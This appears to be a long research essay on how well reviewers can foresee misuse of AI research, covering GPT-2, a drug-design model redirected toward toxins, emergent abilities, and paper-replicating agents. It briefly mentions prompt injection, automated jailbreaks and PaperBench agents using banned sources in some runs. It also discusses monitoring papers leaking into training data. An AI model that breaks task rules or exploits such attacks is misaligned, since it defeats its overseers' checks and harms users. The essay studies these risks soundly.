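Many AI researchers objected to OpenAI's decision. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech who also directed research at Nvidia, told The Verge that it put academics at a big disadvantage and would not stop the people most likely to abuse the model, because a government running online propaganda could easily pay to build its own. Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news, thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger and had not spent enough time proving that the model was dangerous. He said producers of fake news mostly copy and paste pieces of other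 stories, so the quality of the writing rarely holds them back. Spam filters also check signals other than the text, such as the sender's internet address.

Miles Brundage, a research scientist at OpenAI, replied that the company had consulted outside experts and was warning about a broader class of systems as well as GPT-2. He admitted that OpenAI should have made this distinction clearer. He also pointed out that releasing the full model would be irreversible.

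Other teams tested the argument that withholding GPT-2 was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe report that two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that an attacker could do the same. A group at the University of Washington built Grover, a generator designed to write fake news, so that people could study the threat and develop defences. The group published the code immediately and the largest model several months later.

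Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, supported open release throughout, but his reasons changed. He first criticised the delay in releasing GPT-2 because he thought such models were not dangerous. Later, when his own team published a similar model in full, he accepted that they were dangerous and argued that this made openness more important. Both arguments can be reasonable, but together they would justify releasing a model however dangerous it was.

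### What the monitoring found

By August OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use but several beneficial uses, such as completing code and helping with grammar, according to MIT Technology Review. Its partners at Cornell University found that readers took GPT-2's output for genuine news nearly as often as they did New York Times articles. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, documentation or actual cases.

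How reassuring this is depends on how likely OpenAI was to notice misuse. Suppose a reviewer had put the chance of serious misuse during those months at 30%. Finding nothing would lower that estimate to 8% if monitoring had an 80% chance of catching such misuse, but only to 26% if monitoring had a 20% chance. OpenAI's other findings suggest that the chance of catching it was closer to the lower figure, because the company also reported that people found GPT-2's text convincing and that machine-written text was hard to detect. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Its November statement appeared on the same day as the full model, so it could not cover any misuse that followed that release.

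OpenAI's list looks too pessimistic as a warning about GPT-2 in 2019, and the critics who thought the danger exaggerated were probably right. But the company was also warning about later years. According to The Week's *What makes OpenAI’s text robot ‘malicious’?*, Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said in early 2019 that the company was "not sounding the alarm" yet, but that this might change after two or three more years of progress. In November the company again predicted that misuse would become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent. Nine months of experience with GPT-2 is not enough to test that prediction.

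Some of the capabilities and misuse OpenAI feared soon appeared. Grover could write fake news to order, although OpenAI saw nobody misusing GPT-2 in this way. Criminals also impersonated a chief executive, but they used artificial speech rather than text. Rao's objection would still apply to stronger models. If a propagandist struggles mainly to get people to read and share an article, better writing helps only a little.

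### The drug-discovery researchers

Unlike OpenAI, Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who used machine learning to search for new medicines, did not consider the danger of their own software until someone else raised it. In 2021 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological arms control invited their company to explain how people might misuse such technology. The researchers later wrote that they had never thought about this before, even during projects on Ebola and neurotoxins. Invitations to this conference often prompt speakers to think about the dangers of their work before they arrive, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, an account of the series.

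To prepare the talk, the team adapted their drug-design software to look for toxic molecules. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons and new structures that it predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers didn't make or test any of them, and they withheld the operational details when they published their warning in 2022.

Others disagree about how much danger this revealed. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods for designing cancer drugs, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such software but did not show that the new structures were poisonous. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear unreasonable and remarked that the world already has enough chemical weapons. A list of untested new poisons may not help attackers much if they can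 choose from known ones.

Whatever the size of the risk, the researchers could have recognized it years earlier. They understood the software and knew it could predict toxicity, so they only needed someone to ask them whether it could be misused, not a later invention or rare expertise.

### Does foresight depend on the kind of output?

These cases are a small test of whether reviewers can predict misuse better for a specific tool, dataset or set of model weights, which they can examine directly, than for a general method.

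| Case | Kind of output | Misuse discussed at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples, 2013 | General weakness | None | Weakness persisted for at least ten years |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Trained model | Fake news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing | OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 |
| Drug-design software, 2021 | Specific tool | None until the conference invitation | Team showed the danger on a computer only |
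| Prompt injection, 2022 | General weakness | Mostly pranks, with some concern | Browser and email tools became exposed by early 2024 |
| Automated jailbreaks, 2023 | Attack method with code | Little harm at first, more as systems act on their own | Models became more capable |

GPT-2 fits the view that misuse is easier to predict for a specific tool than for a general method, since OpenAI could name four misuses after testing the model. Adversarial examples also fit, because the researchers who discovered them named no misuses. Two other cases don't fit. The drug-design software was a specific tool, but its makers overlooked the danger until somebody asked. The jailbreak paper described a general method and correctly identified what would make it more dangerous.

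If foresight means raising the right concern without outside prompting, researchers showed it for one of the two specific outputs (GPT-2) and, on a strict count, one of the three general ones (the jailbreak method). Even if both successes had been specific outputs, that would be weak evidence of a difference between the two groups, because two successes assigned at random among the five cases would both be specific outputs one time in ten. The cases are also a poor sample of AI research, because they are well known partly for the trouble or argument they caused.

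The difference in dates also makes the comparison harder. AI researchers began to debate withholding results widely only in 2019, so Szegedy and colleagues may have left out misuse because few people in their field wrote about it at the time. OpenAI's staff were already alert to the issue. Nearly a year before announcing GPT-2, the company predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

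GPT-2 also shows that one project can produce both a trained model and a method. OpenAI withheld the trained model, whose misuse it could imagine, but published the paper describing the method on the day it announced GPT-2. The announcement described GPT-2 as a scaled-up version of an earlier model and predicted that more data and computing power would improve it further. Anyone who wanted to build the stronger systems that OpenAI feared could therefore learn more from what it published than from the withheld weights.

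The cases better support a narrower claim, that reviewers can foresee different things about different outputs. Testing a tool can show what it can do, but not whether or when anyone will want to use it for harm. A reviewer of a general method may be unable to name the victim but can still say what would make the method dangerous, as Zou and colleagues did. In September 2022, a reviewer could have soundly rated prompt injection as low risk as long as models only wrote text for people to read. Once developers gave models access to email, anyone could have seen that this rating no longer applied.

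## Why is it hard to infer later capabilities from an early result?

A reviewer who clears a paper as harmless for now, as one could have done with a paper on prompt injection in 2022, is also guessing how long it will stay harmless. Even careful measurements of a result describe only the models, tools and readers of the time.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

The scaling formula predicts a model's average error, which can be a poor guide to the particular ability an attacker wants. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), by a group at Anthropic that included Kaplan and Amodei, showed this with GPT-3's arithmetic. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. On a test of language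 understanding where guessing would score 25%, DeepMind's Gopher model scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion.

The average loss can fall smoothly even when a skill jumps like this, because any one skill affects only a tiny part of the text a model learns to predict. Suppose, for illustration, that one word in 10,000 depends on knowing how to add. If the model's probability for the correct word in those places rises from 1% to 80%, its loss there falls by ln 80, or about 4.4. Averaged over all the text, the fall is about 0.0004, which is too small to notice in a total loss of around 2.

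Ganguli and colleagues argued that this combination is a problem for safety, because predictable loss gives companies a reason to pay for the next model, but nobody can list beforehand what that model will do. Some abilities stay hidden even after training, until a user types the right input. For example, the company behind AI Dungeon had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found prompts that got it to discuss any subject. The three jumps in the paper involve harmless abilities (the third is writing short programs), but Ganguli and colleagues warned that harmful ones might appear in the same way.

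### How a small gain can look like a new ability

A test score can improve suddenly without a sudden change inside the model. Gwern explains chain-of-thought prompting by arguing that slightly more reliable steps make a whole problem much easier to get right. The same reasoning applies to any task whose steps must all succeed. The effect is much stronger on tasks with more steps, as the table shows for steps that succeed or fail independently.

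| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% | Almost 0 |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

A tester who gave the 90% model a hundred attempts at the 50-step task would have a 60% chance of seeing no success, and could then reasonably report that the model lacked the ability. Its successor, with 99% reliability per step, would complete the task three times in five.

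Going from 90% to 99% adds only nine percentage points, but it removes nine out of ten errors, which may take a lot of training. The steps in a real task are also rarely independent, and a model that corrects its own mistakes will do better than the table suggests.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and other researchers described abilities they called "emergent", where models score near chance on a task until they reach a certain size and then improve sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that at least some of these jumps result from how researchers score the models' answers.

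GPT-3's addition scores show how this could happen. A sum with one wrong digit is marked wrong, so the scores follow the same pattern as the table above. If each digit of a three-digit answer is equally likely to be right, independently of the others, overall scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of 22%, 43% and 93%. Counting correct digits would therefore have shown a fairly steady improvement.

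Partial-credit scoring only helps reviewers with abilities they have already thought of measuring. The all-or-nothing score is also often more relevant to misuse, because an attack program that is 90% correct may do nothing. Reviewers would therefore want the partial-credit score for early warning and the all-or-nothing score to judge whether anybody could cause harm yet.

Changing the score does not remove every irregularity. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the rest, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped, or followed no clear trend. Minor choices in the setup could change the trend. Two research groups used the same test of common-sense questions, but one gave its models fewer answers to choose from. That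 group's scores rose and fell, while the other's followed a clean trend. On another test, one group's results seemed to show no trend only because its models were too similar in loss.

Lourie and colleagues drew on only two projects, and they accept that better techniques may eventually make such predictions routine. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that results are still mixed, and that choosing metrics carefully reduces the irregularity but doesn't eliminate it. It also cites a more encouraging finding from 2025, that models with the same loss have similar abilities if they learned from the same data. Developers can use this to compare models of different sizes or designs, but not to predict abilities at a loss that no model has yet reached.

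### Methods that pay off only at scale

Researchers usually try a new method on small models because large ones are expensive. A small test is a fair guide to how the method will perform on large models if it saves the same share of computing at every size, but some methods save a larger share as models grow.

The standard measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to match an old one. If the errors of both methods follow power laws in compute, with exponent α for the old method and a larger exponent β for the new one, the gain is proportional to C^(1 − α/β), where C is the old method's compute. With invented exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, a millionfold increase in C multiplies the gain by about 16, so a method that looked twice as efficient in a small test would be about 32 times as efficient in a large one.

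Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for such methods in the recent history of language models. Better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, according to an earlier estimate. To find the sources of this gain, they built a small transformer (the type of network behind the GPT models) and undid its improvements one by one. Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain. The improvements and the transformer design together made training 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the main earlier type of network, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

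They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extending both trends to the computing budgets of 2023 gives transformers a 352-fold advantage.

The other change whose benefit grew with scale was a correction to advice from Kaplan and colleagues, who had shown how to extrapolate from small experiments. They recommended using extra compute mostly for larger models. Later work found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, and that the team got the balance wrong partly because its models were small. The two recipes work about equally well at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the newer one has a 3.7-fold advantage at 2023 compute budgets.

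Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gain they can reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes. This share is uncertain because it is extrapolated from models with under 30 million parameters to models thousands of times larger. Few people have tried to scale up LSTMs, so better tuning might also narrow the gap. But the two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference between the exponents by a quarter in either direction.

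*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, had concluded instead that changes in the exponents contributed almost nothing. It fitted formulas to the published results of many different models, whereas Gundlach and colleagues changed one thing at a time, which is a better way to isolate a cause. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) now accepts that algorithmic progress has largely favoured large scales, though it adds no new experiment.

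A reviewer who sees one small test of a new method can't tell whether the method is more like the transformer or one of the many minor improvements. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods do worse than existing ones in small models and better in large ones. Asking the authors for results at several model sizes would help, since the difference between LSTMs and transformers was already visible in models that a university could afford to train. Most methods would show no such difference, so a reviewer who treated every modest result as a possible next transformer would hold back much harmless work.

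### Getting more out of a finished model

People can also improve a model after its developer has finished training it. Davidson and colleagues made this case in 2023 in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, and helped to establish compute-equivalent gain as a measure for comparing such improvements with larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about ten times as much pretraining compute, but made each use of the model more expensive. Developers give reasoning models extra training, so this figure is only a rough guide to how much users can improve a model they already have.

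*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI agents could replicate machine-learning papers. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2% at first and 24.4% with a different scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task), according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new research agent benchmark Paperbench*. The new scaffold made the model keep working until its time ran out. With 36 hours instead of 12, o1 reached 26%, as The Decoder's *AI struggles to match human researchers in paper replication test* reports. Its score had roughly doubled without any retraining. The new scaffold lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, from 21% to 16.1%.

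Someone who tested o1 for hazards with only the first scaffold would have missed half of what it could do on this task. A company that runs a model on its own servers can test it again when a better scaffold appears and restrict access if necessary, but it can't restrict access after releasing the weights.

### Agents that implement published methods

Shevlane and Dafoe expected other researchers to turn published methods into tools that less skilled people could use. AI agents can now do some of that work on request by reading a paper and writing the code.

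PaperBench was an early measure of this ability. Starace and colleagues had agents try to replicate 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference without using the original authors' code. They then ran each agent's program on a fresh machine, and a language model checked the output against a list of requirements written with help from the papers' authors. The best agent in April 2025, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned 21% of the available credit on average. On three of the papers, doctoral researchers in machine learning earned 41% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, and o1 earned 27%.

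Scores have probably risen a good deal since, but current figures are hard to compare. The leaderboard in LLM Stats' *PaperBench* lists 63.5% for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, without stating which version of the test it took. o1 scored 43.4% on a lighter version, which gives credit for code without running it. The trend is clearer on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, where the best score rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), which reports those figures, warns that an older model's score is a poor guide to a newer model's performance.

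What researchers release makes a large difference to whether others can reproduce their results. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025. The best agent succeeded on 41% of papers with published code, data and trained weights, 27% of those without the weights, and 15% of those without the code. These sets of papers may differ in other ways that explain part of the gap, but the pattern fits Shevlane and Dafoe's view that code helps weaker groups.

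Salunkhe and colleagues tested no agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the best systems may do better. Their strongest agent overall ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which anyone can download. This makes the result more relevant to misuse, because a criminal could run such a model privately, with no company monitoring the requests.

Agents still often fail to reproduce published results in other sciences. For *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), specialists prepared 93 tasks based on papers in fields such as photonics, chemistry and materials science. The best of ten agent set-ups averaged 59% of the available credit but fully reproduced only 14% of the results. For 71 of the 93 tasks, no set-up fully reproduced the result.

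In the tests, these agents have to reproduce a particular published result, while an attacker only needs a method that works well enough. But the agents also get a clear goal and suitable hardware, and an attacker may have to adapt the method to a target that isn't in the paper.

Agents are currently much better at carrying out research than at deciding what research to do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished conference papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and time on graphics processors. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the experiments poorly chosen and the conclusions unsupported. The agents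 had dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Still, repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. The engineering success matters more than the rejections for predicting misuse, because someone who follows a published paper doesn't need to come up with the idea.

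Agents therefore seem to be widening Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", the range of people who can use a published result but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Agents have reduced the skill needed to apply a result more than the skill needed to discover it. If they become good at discovery as well, more people will be able to reach a result without the paper, and withholding any one paper will achieve less.

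### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence that AI help can fall short of expectations comes from a biology experiment reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both could search the internet, but only one could also use the leading language models, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The participants spent eight weeks on tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

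Only 4 of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small (P = 0.759). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

The trial can't rule out a substantial effect, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40% with language models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with language models progressed further through most of the procedures. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They caution against using the trial to estimate the worst that advanced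 AI could do, since both the models and people's skill at using them are improving.

The result is a good reason not to treat high scores on written biology tests as proof that novices can do laboratory work. It applies less to AI research, where an agent can often do all the work on a computer. Novices in the laboratory had to handle cells themselves and had trouble recognizing wrong advice. Someone who asks an agent to implement an attack on a language model can run the program and see whether it works.

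### Papers as training data

The huge quantities of text used to train later language models can also include a published paper and its code, so a user may learn the method from a model without having heard of the paper. A reviewer in 2013 had little reason to consider this, because Szegedy and colleagues studied networks trained on images.

People who design tests for AI agents now take seriously the possibility that the agents have seen the answers in training. Kirgis and colleagues used unpublished papers so that the agents could not have memorized the findings. *PAPERBENCHX* released only 12 of its 93 tasks, partly to keep the rest out of future models' training data. Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may have seen some of the papers' code in training, but they doubt that memory alone would often be enough, because the computers they used seldom matched the original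 authors' set-up.

A reviewer can't learn from any of this how much a single paper adds to a model's abilities. One paper is a tiny fraction of the training text, and its influence probably depends on how many tutorials, summaries and programs repeat its content. An agent that can browse the web may not need to remember the paper at all. PaperBench agents could search online, and in 10 of 646 runs they used sources from a banned list, which included the original authors' code.

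Withdrawing a paper and deleting it from a website does not remove what existing models have learned from it, and people who have downloaded those models can keep using them.

Text could also influence a model without anyone intending harm. For instance, a paper on how developers monitor their models might end up in the training data of a model they later need to monitor. This would be an information hazard but not misuse, so a reviewer who considered only human attackers would overlook it.

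## How well do experts forecast the effects of research?

Early measurements of a result are weak evidence of its later uses, but experienced reviewers might still predict those uses better than chance. A direct test would have reviewers rate many AI papers for misuse potential before publication, then check years later which papers had helped attackers. A search found no published test of this kind, though AI companies may have run one privately. The closest evidence is about people predicting other things, such as how often other scientists would cite a paper, which of two methods would work better, or how quickly AI would improve.

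### Two committees judge the same papers

Reviewers who can foresee a paper's effects should at least tend to agree with one another. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran paper selection for NeurIPS, sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101, but they disagreed on the other 43, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*).

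If a different committee had chosen the programme, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. The two committees agreed on 74% of all papers, compared with the roughly 64% expected if they had chosen at random. The experiment included few accepted papers, so the overlap between the two lists could be anywhere from 38% to a little over 60%. The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment and again found that a second committee would have changed about half of the list, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

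To find the source of the disagreement, Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = f + b + ε

Here f is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, b is the reviewer's general generosity or harshness, and ε is the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. Their variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. So even after correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

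If every paper had a right answer, one committee or the other was wrong about each of the 43 papers they disagreed on, so their average error rate was at least 13%. But agreement doesn't prove accuracy. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by the length of their reference lists would agree perfectly. Hazard reviewers who work for one company could likewise agree only because they share its assumptions.

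### Which papers other scientists will use

One of the six conditions for misuse is that other researchers build on the result, which citations roughly measure. Seven years after the conference, Cortes and Lawrence measured the correlation between the reviewers' ratings and the papers' citation counts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They used log₁₀(1 + citations) so that a few highly cited papers wouldn't dominate the correlation.

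| Reviewers' rating | Papers | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Accepted | 0.05 |
| Quality | Rejected | 0.22 |
| Potential for major impact (yes or no) | Accepted | 0.16 |
| Confidence in their own review | Accepted | 0.25 |

Among accepted papers, the quality score had no detectable relationship with citations. Answers to the question about major impact predicted citations slightly better, but their correlation of 0.16 explains less than 3% of the variation, and the two committees agreed on them much less than on quality. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing both makes reviewers confident and attracts citations.

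The quality scores predicted citations better for rejected papers, of which Cortes and Lawrence traced 680. They concluded that reviewers are better at recognizing weak papers than at ranking strong ones. Part of the difference may be statistical, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores can hide a real relationship. One rejected paper still received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

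Medical journals show a similar pattern. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed manuscripts submitted to three elite journals and judged that editors and reviewers generally made good decisions. The three journals accepted 62 of the 1,008 manuscripts, and other journals later published 757 of the rest, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*. The accepted papers were cited more on average than the rejected ones, but the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

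Chance alone could explain why the journals accepted none of the top 14 papers. If they had drawn their 62 papers at random from the 819 eventually published, they would have picked about one of the top 14 on average, and none a third of the time. The result is not good evidence that the journals were biased against the most influential papers, but it also gives no sign that they could recognize them. For hazard review, this is more worrying than a low average correlation, because a reviewer needs to find the few papers with extreme effects.

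Rejection gives some indication of how much a paper will later be used. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* compared papers that one journal had rejected with other papers in the journals that later published them. The rejected papers received about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the same journal, and they fell below that median for 93% of the journals analyzed.

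Some papers become influential only after years of neglect. Van Raan, who named them "Sleeping Beauties", described them by how long they go unnoticed, how few citations they receive in that time, and how many they gain in the four years after other scientists discover them. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) reports that existing models of citation growth could not predict such late recognition. The most extreme cases became important in disciplines other than the one where they first appeared. A hazard reviewer who knows a paper's field may therefore know little about the field where people will eventually use it.

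All of this evidence has an obvious limit. Citations measure academic interest, and criminals who use a paper don't cite it.

### Grant panels and the problem of missing outcomes

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses panels of scientists to score grant applications from 0 (best) to 100. In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared these scores with the results of more than 130,000 funded grants. According to the summary in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, grants whose scores were one standard deviation worse went on to earn 15% fewer citations, and they also led to fewer high-impact publications (down 19%) and fewer later patents (down 14%). The relationship remained when Li and Agha compared applicants with similar track records, which suggests that the panels learned something from the proposals themselves.

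Fang, Bowen and Casadevall objected in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) that many of these grants had scores too poor to win funding today. They re-analysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better and found that the score explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If someone picked one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better score just 54% of the time. Grants with scores of 2 or better earned more citations than the rest, but scores between 3 and 20 were almost useless for predicting citations. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% led to no citations.

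Lindner and Nakamura (2015), two members of the NIH's own review centre, argued in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* that funded grants are not a fair test of its review panels. They observed that the NIH funds few applications with poor scores and doesn't choose those exceptions at random. It also negotiates with applicants to address the problems that reviewers identified. A project may therefore succeed because the applicant fixed the flaw behind its poor score, which would make the panel look wrong.

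Hazard review has a worse version of the same difficulty, because nobody sees what a redacted paper would have led to if it had been published in full. The NIH can at least see the results of the applications it approves and count them within a few years.

Li and Agha's findings are compatible with those of Fang and colleagues. Panels can separate strong applications from weak ones across the full range of quality, but can barely rank the good ones. By analogy, hazard reviewers might be able to dismiss papers with no plausible misuse but not tell which of the rest are dangerous. Their judgments would then be useful for deciding which papers to examine more closely, but a poor basis for withholding a particular paper.

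### Guessing which AI method works better

Predictions about AI research itself are closer to the hazard reviewer's task. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and asked which had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks (standard tests). Both methods in a pair were tested in the same paper, so differences between laboratories would not distort the comparison.

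Twenty-five specialists in language technology made predictions for 45 pairs. Five of them judged each pair from summaries that left out the results, spending about nine minutes per pair. Most had published on the topic they were judging. The majority vote was right for 22 pairs, or 48.9%, no better than chance. Using only the most accurate expert on each topic raised the figure to 60%, but this overstates the experts' accuracy, because Wen and colleagues picked them by their results on those same pairs.

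Individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, which is not much more than the 69% expected if five people answered by tossing coins. Complicated mathematics also tended to mislead the experts, who often favoured the more mathematical method when it was the weaker one.

With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the language model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up older papers. This system got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4%), only seven more than the majority vote. The evidence that the system has some skill is stronger, since it scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs and 63.6% on a small set of unpublished ideas.

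A hazard reviewer usually has an advantage over these experts because the finished paper reports how well its method worked. But the reviewer still has to predict how the method will perform on larger models or different tasks, which the paper does not report. The experts struggled to predict results in their own specialities, which is a reason to doubt a reviewer's confident predictions. The test did not measure the later steps towards misuse, such as whether an attacker will want the method. It also gave the experts two options, one of which was always correct, whereas a hazard reviewer has to consider uses that nobody has listed.

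### Forecasts of AI capabilities

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned forecasts of AI progress on four benchmarks through the forecasting platform Hypermind. The best model at the time solved 7% of the problems in one benchmark, MATH, which is drawn from mathematics contests. The forecasters did not expect a score of 52% until several years later, and Steinhardt was surprised that they predicted so much progress. Within a year, a model from Google scored 50.3%.

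The forecasters also underestimated the score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from secondary school to postgraduate level. They predicted 57%, and the result was 68%. In both cases they had considered a score that high very unlikely. The results on the other two benchmarks were somewhat surprising but within the range they had thought possible. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt and the experts he spoke to had also underestimated progress. He suspected that a typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the forecasters, but nobody had recorded researchers' predictions in advance.

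A reader commenting on *AI forecasting one year in* pointed out that scores on an earlier benchmark, Lambada, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction. A forecaster who had studied many such histories might have given a large jump on MATH a higher probability. The reader conceded that this was easier to see afterwards, and one example chosen for its resemblance to MATH is weak evidence of how often such jumps happen.

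Forecasters sometimes guess too high. On a later Metaculus question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the median forecast was 76.3% and the result was 69.6%. In the biology trial described earlier, far fewer novices with language models completed the core tasks than Hong and colleagues had planned for. A planning assumption is not quite a forecast, but it shows what experienced researchers considered reasonable. A reviewer therefore can't correct for forecasting errors simply by raising every estimate of future capability.

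Some recent AI forecasts have quickly looked wrong. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a forecaster who made ten qualitative predictions for the year in January. By early March, the forecaster thought a separate estimate of how long a software task AI could complete was clearly too conservative. The forecaster had also predicted, about mathematics, that AI would not get a paper into a top journal in 2026. The forecaster at first decided that this prediction had failed, but the outcome was more ambiguous on closer inspection.

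Benchmark scores are easier to forecast than hazards because the forecaster knows the current score, when the result will be measured and how. A reviewer who asks whether a training method will help criminals has no such information. If knowledgeable people can misjudge a benchmark score by tens of percentage points within a year, a reviewer's estimate that a method will add no harmful capability should have a wide margin of error, which should grow with the number of years the estimate covers.

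### What authors wrote about harm

NeurIPS collected predictions about harm on a large scale in 2020, when it required a broader impact statement with every accepted paper. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) categorizes the effects mentioned in 300 of these statements, drawn in random order from 1,899 papers. Most of the common themes were topics that machine-learning researchers already study.

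| Theme | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Employment and work | 6% |
| Media, including misinformation | 6% |

Some authors wrote that malicious people might misuse their work, but Nanayakkara and colleagues did not count how many did. One team's examples were fake news, impersonation and deceit, which closely resemble the misuses OpenAI had listed for GPT-2 the year before. Another team argued that its work only improved an existing technique and so was unlikely to help anyone misuse technology that was already available. Zou and colleagues later defended their automated jailbreaks in much the same way.

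In 9% of the statements, authors said or implied that their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical. Another 10% also came from theoretical papers but discussed indirect effects or possible consequences for society. Authors could easily avoid discussing consequences because the conference's instructions provided the sentence "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence", and some used it without giving a reason.

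Nanayakkara and colleagues did not compare the statements with later events, so their study does not show how accurate the predictions were. Anyone could now make that comparison, since the papers are public and several years old, but most of the statements would be hard to score. A claim that a technique "could be misused" can never turn out to be wrong. Only about 10% of the statements indicated when an effect might occur, and those usually just distinguished immediate effects from long-term ones.

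Researchers may also have put little effort into their statements. Most submissions had a statement of about 100 words. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a separate survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had spent less than two hours on theirs.

### Why researchers may not look

In *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues asked 20 computer scientists at North American universities how they anticipate the unintended consequences of their research. All 20 said that doing so was important, and 18 had worked on research with consequences they hadn't intended, but none did so proactively. Ten said they spent too little time on it, and four said they spent none.

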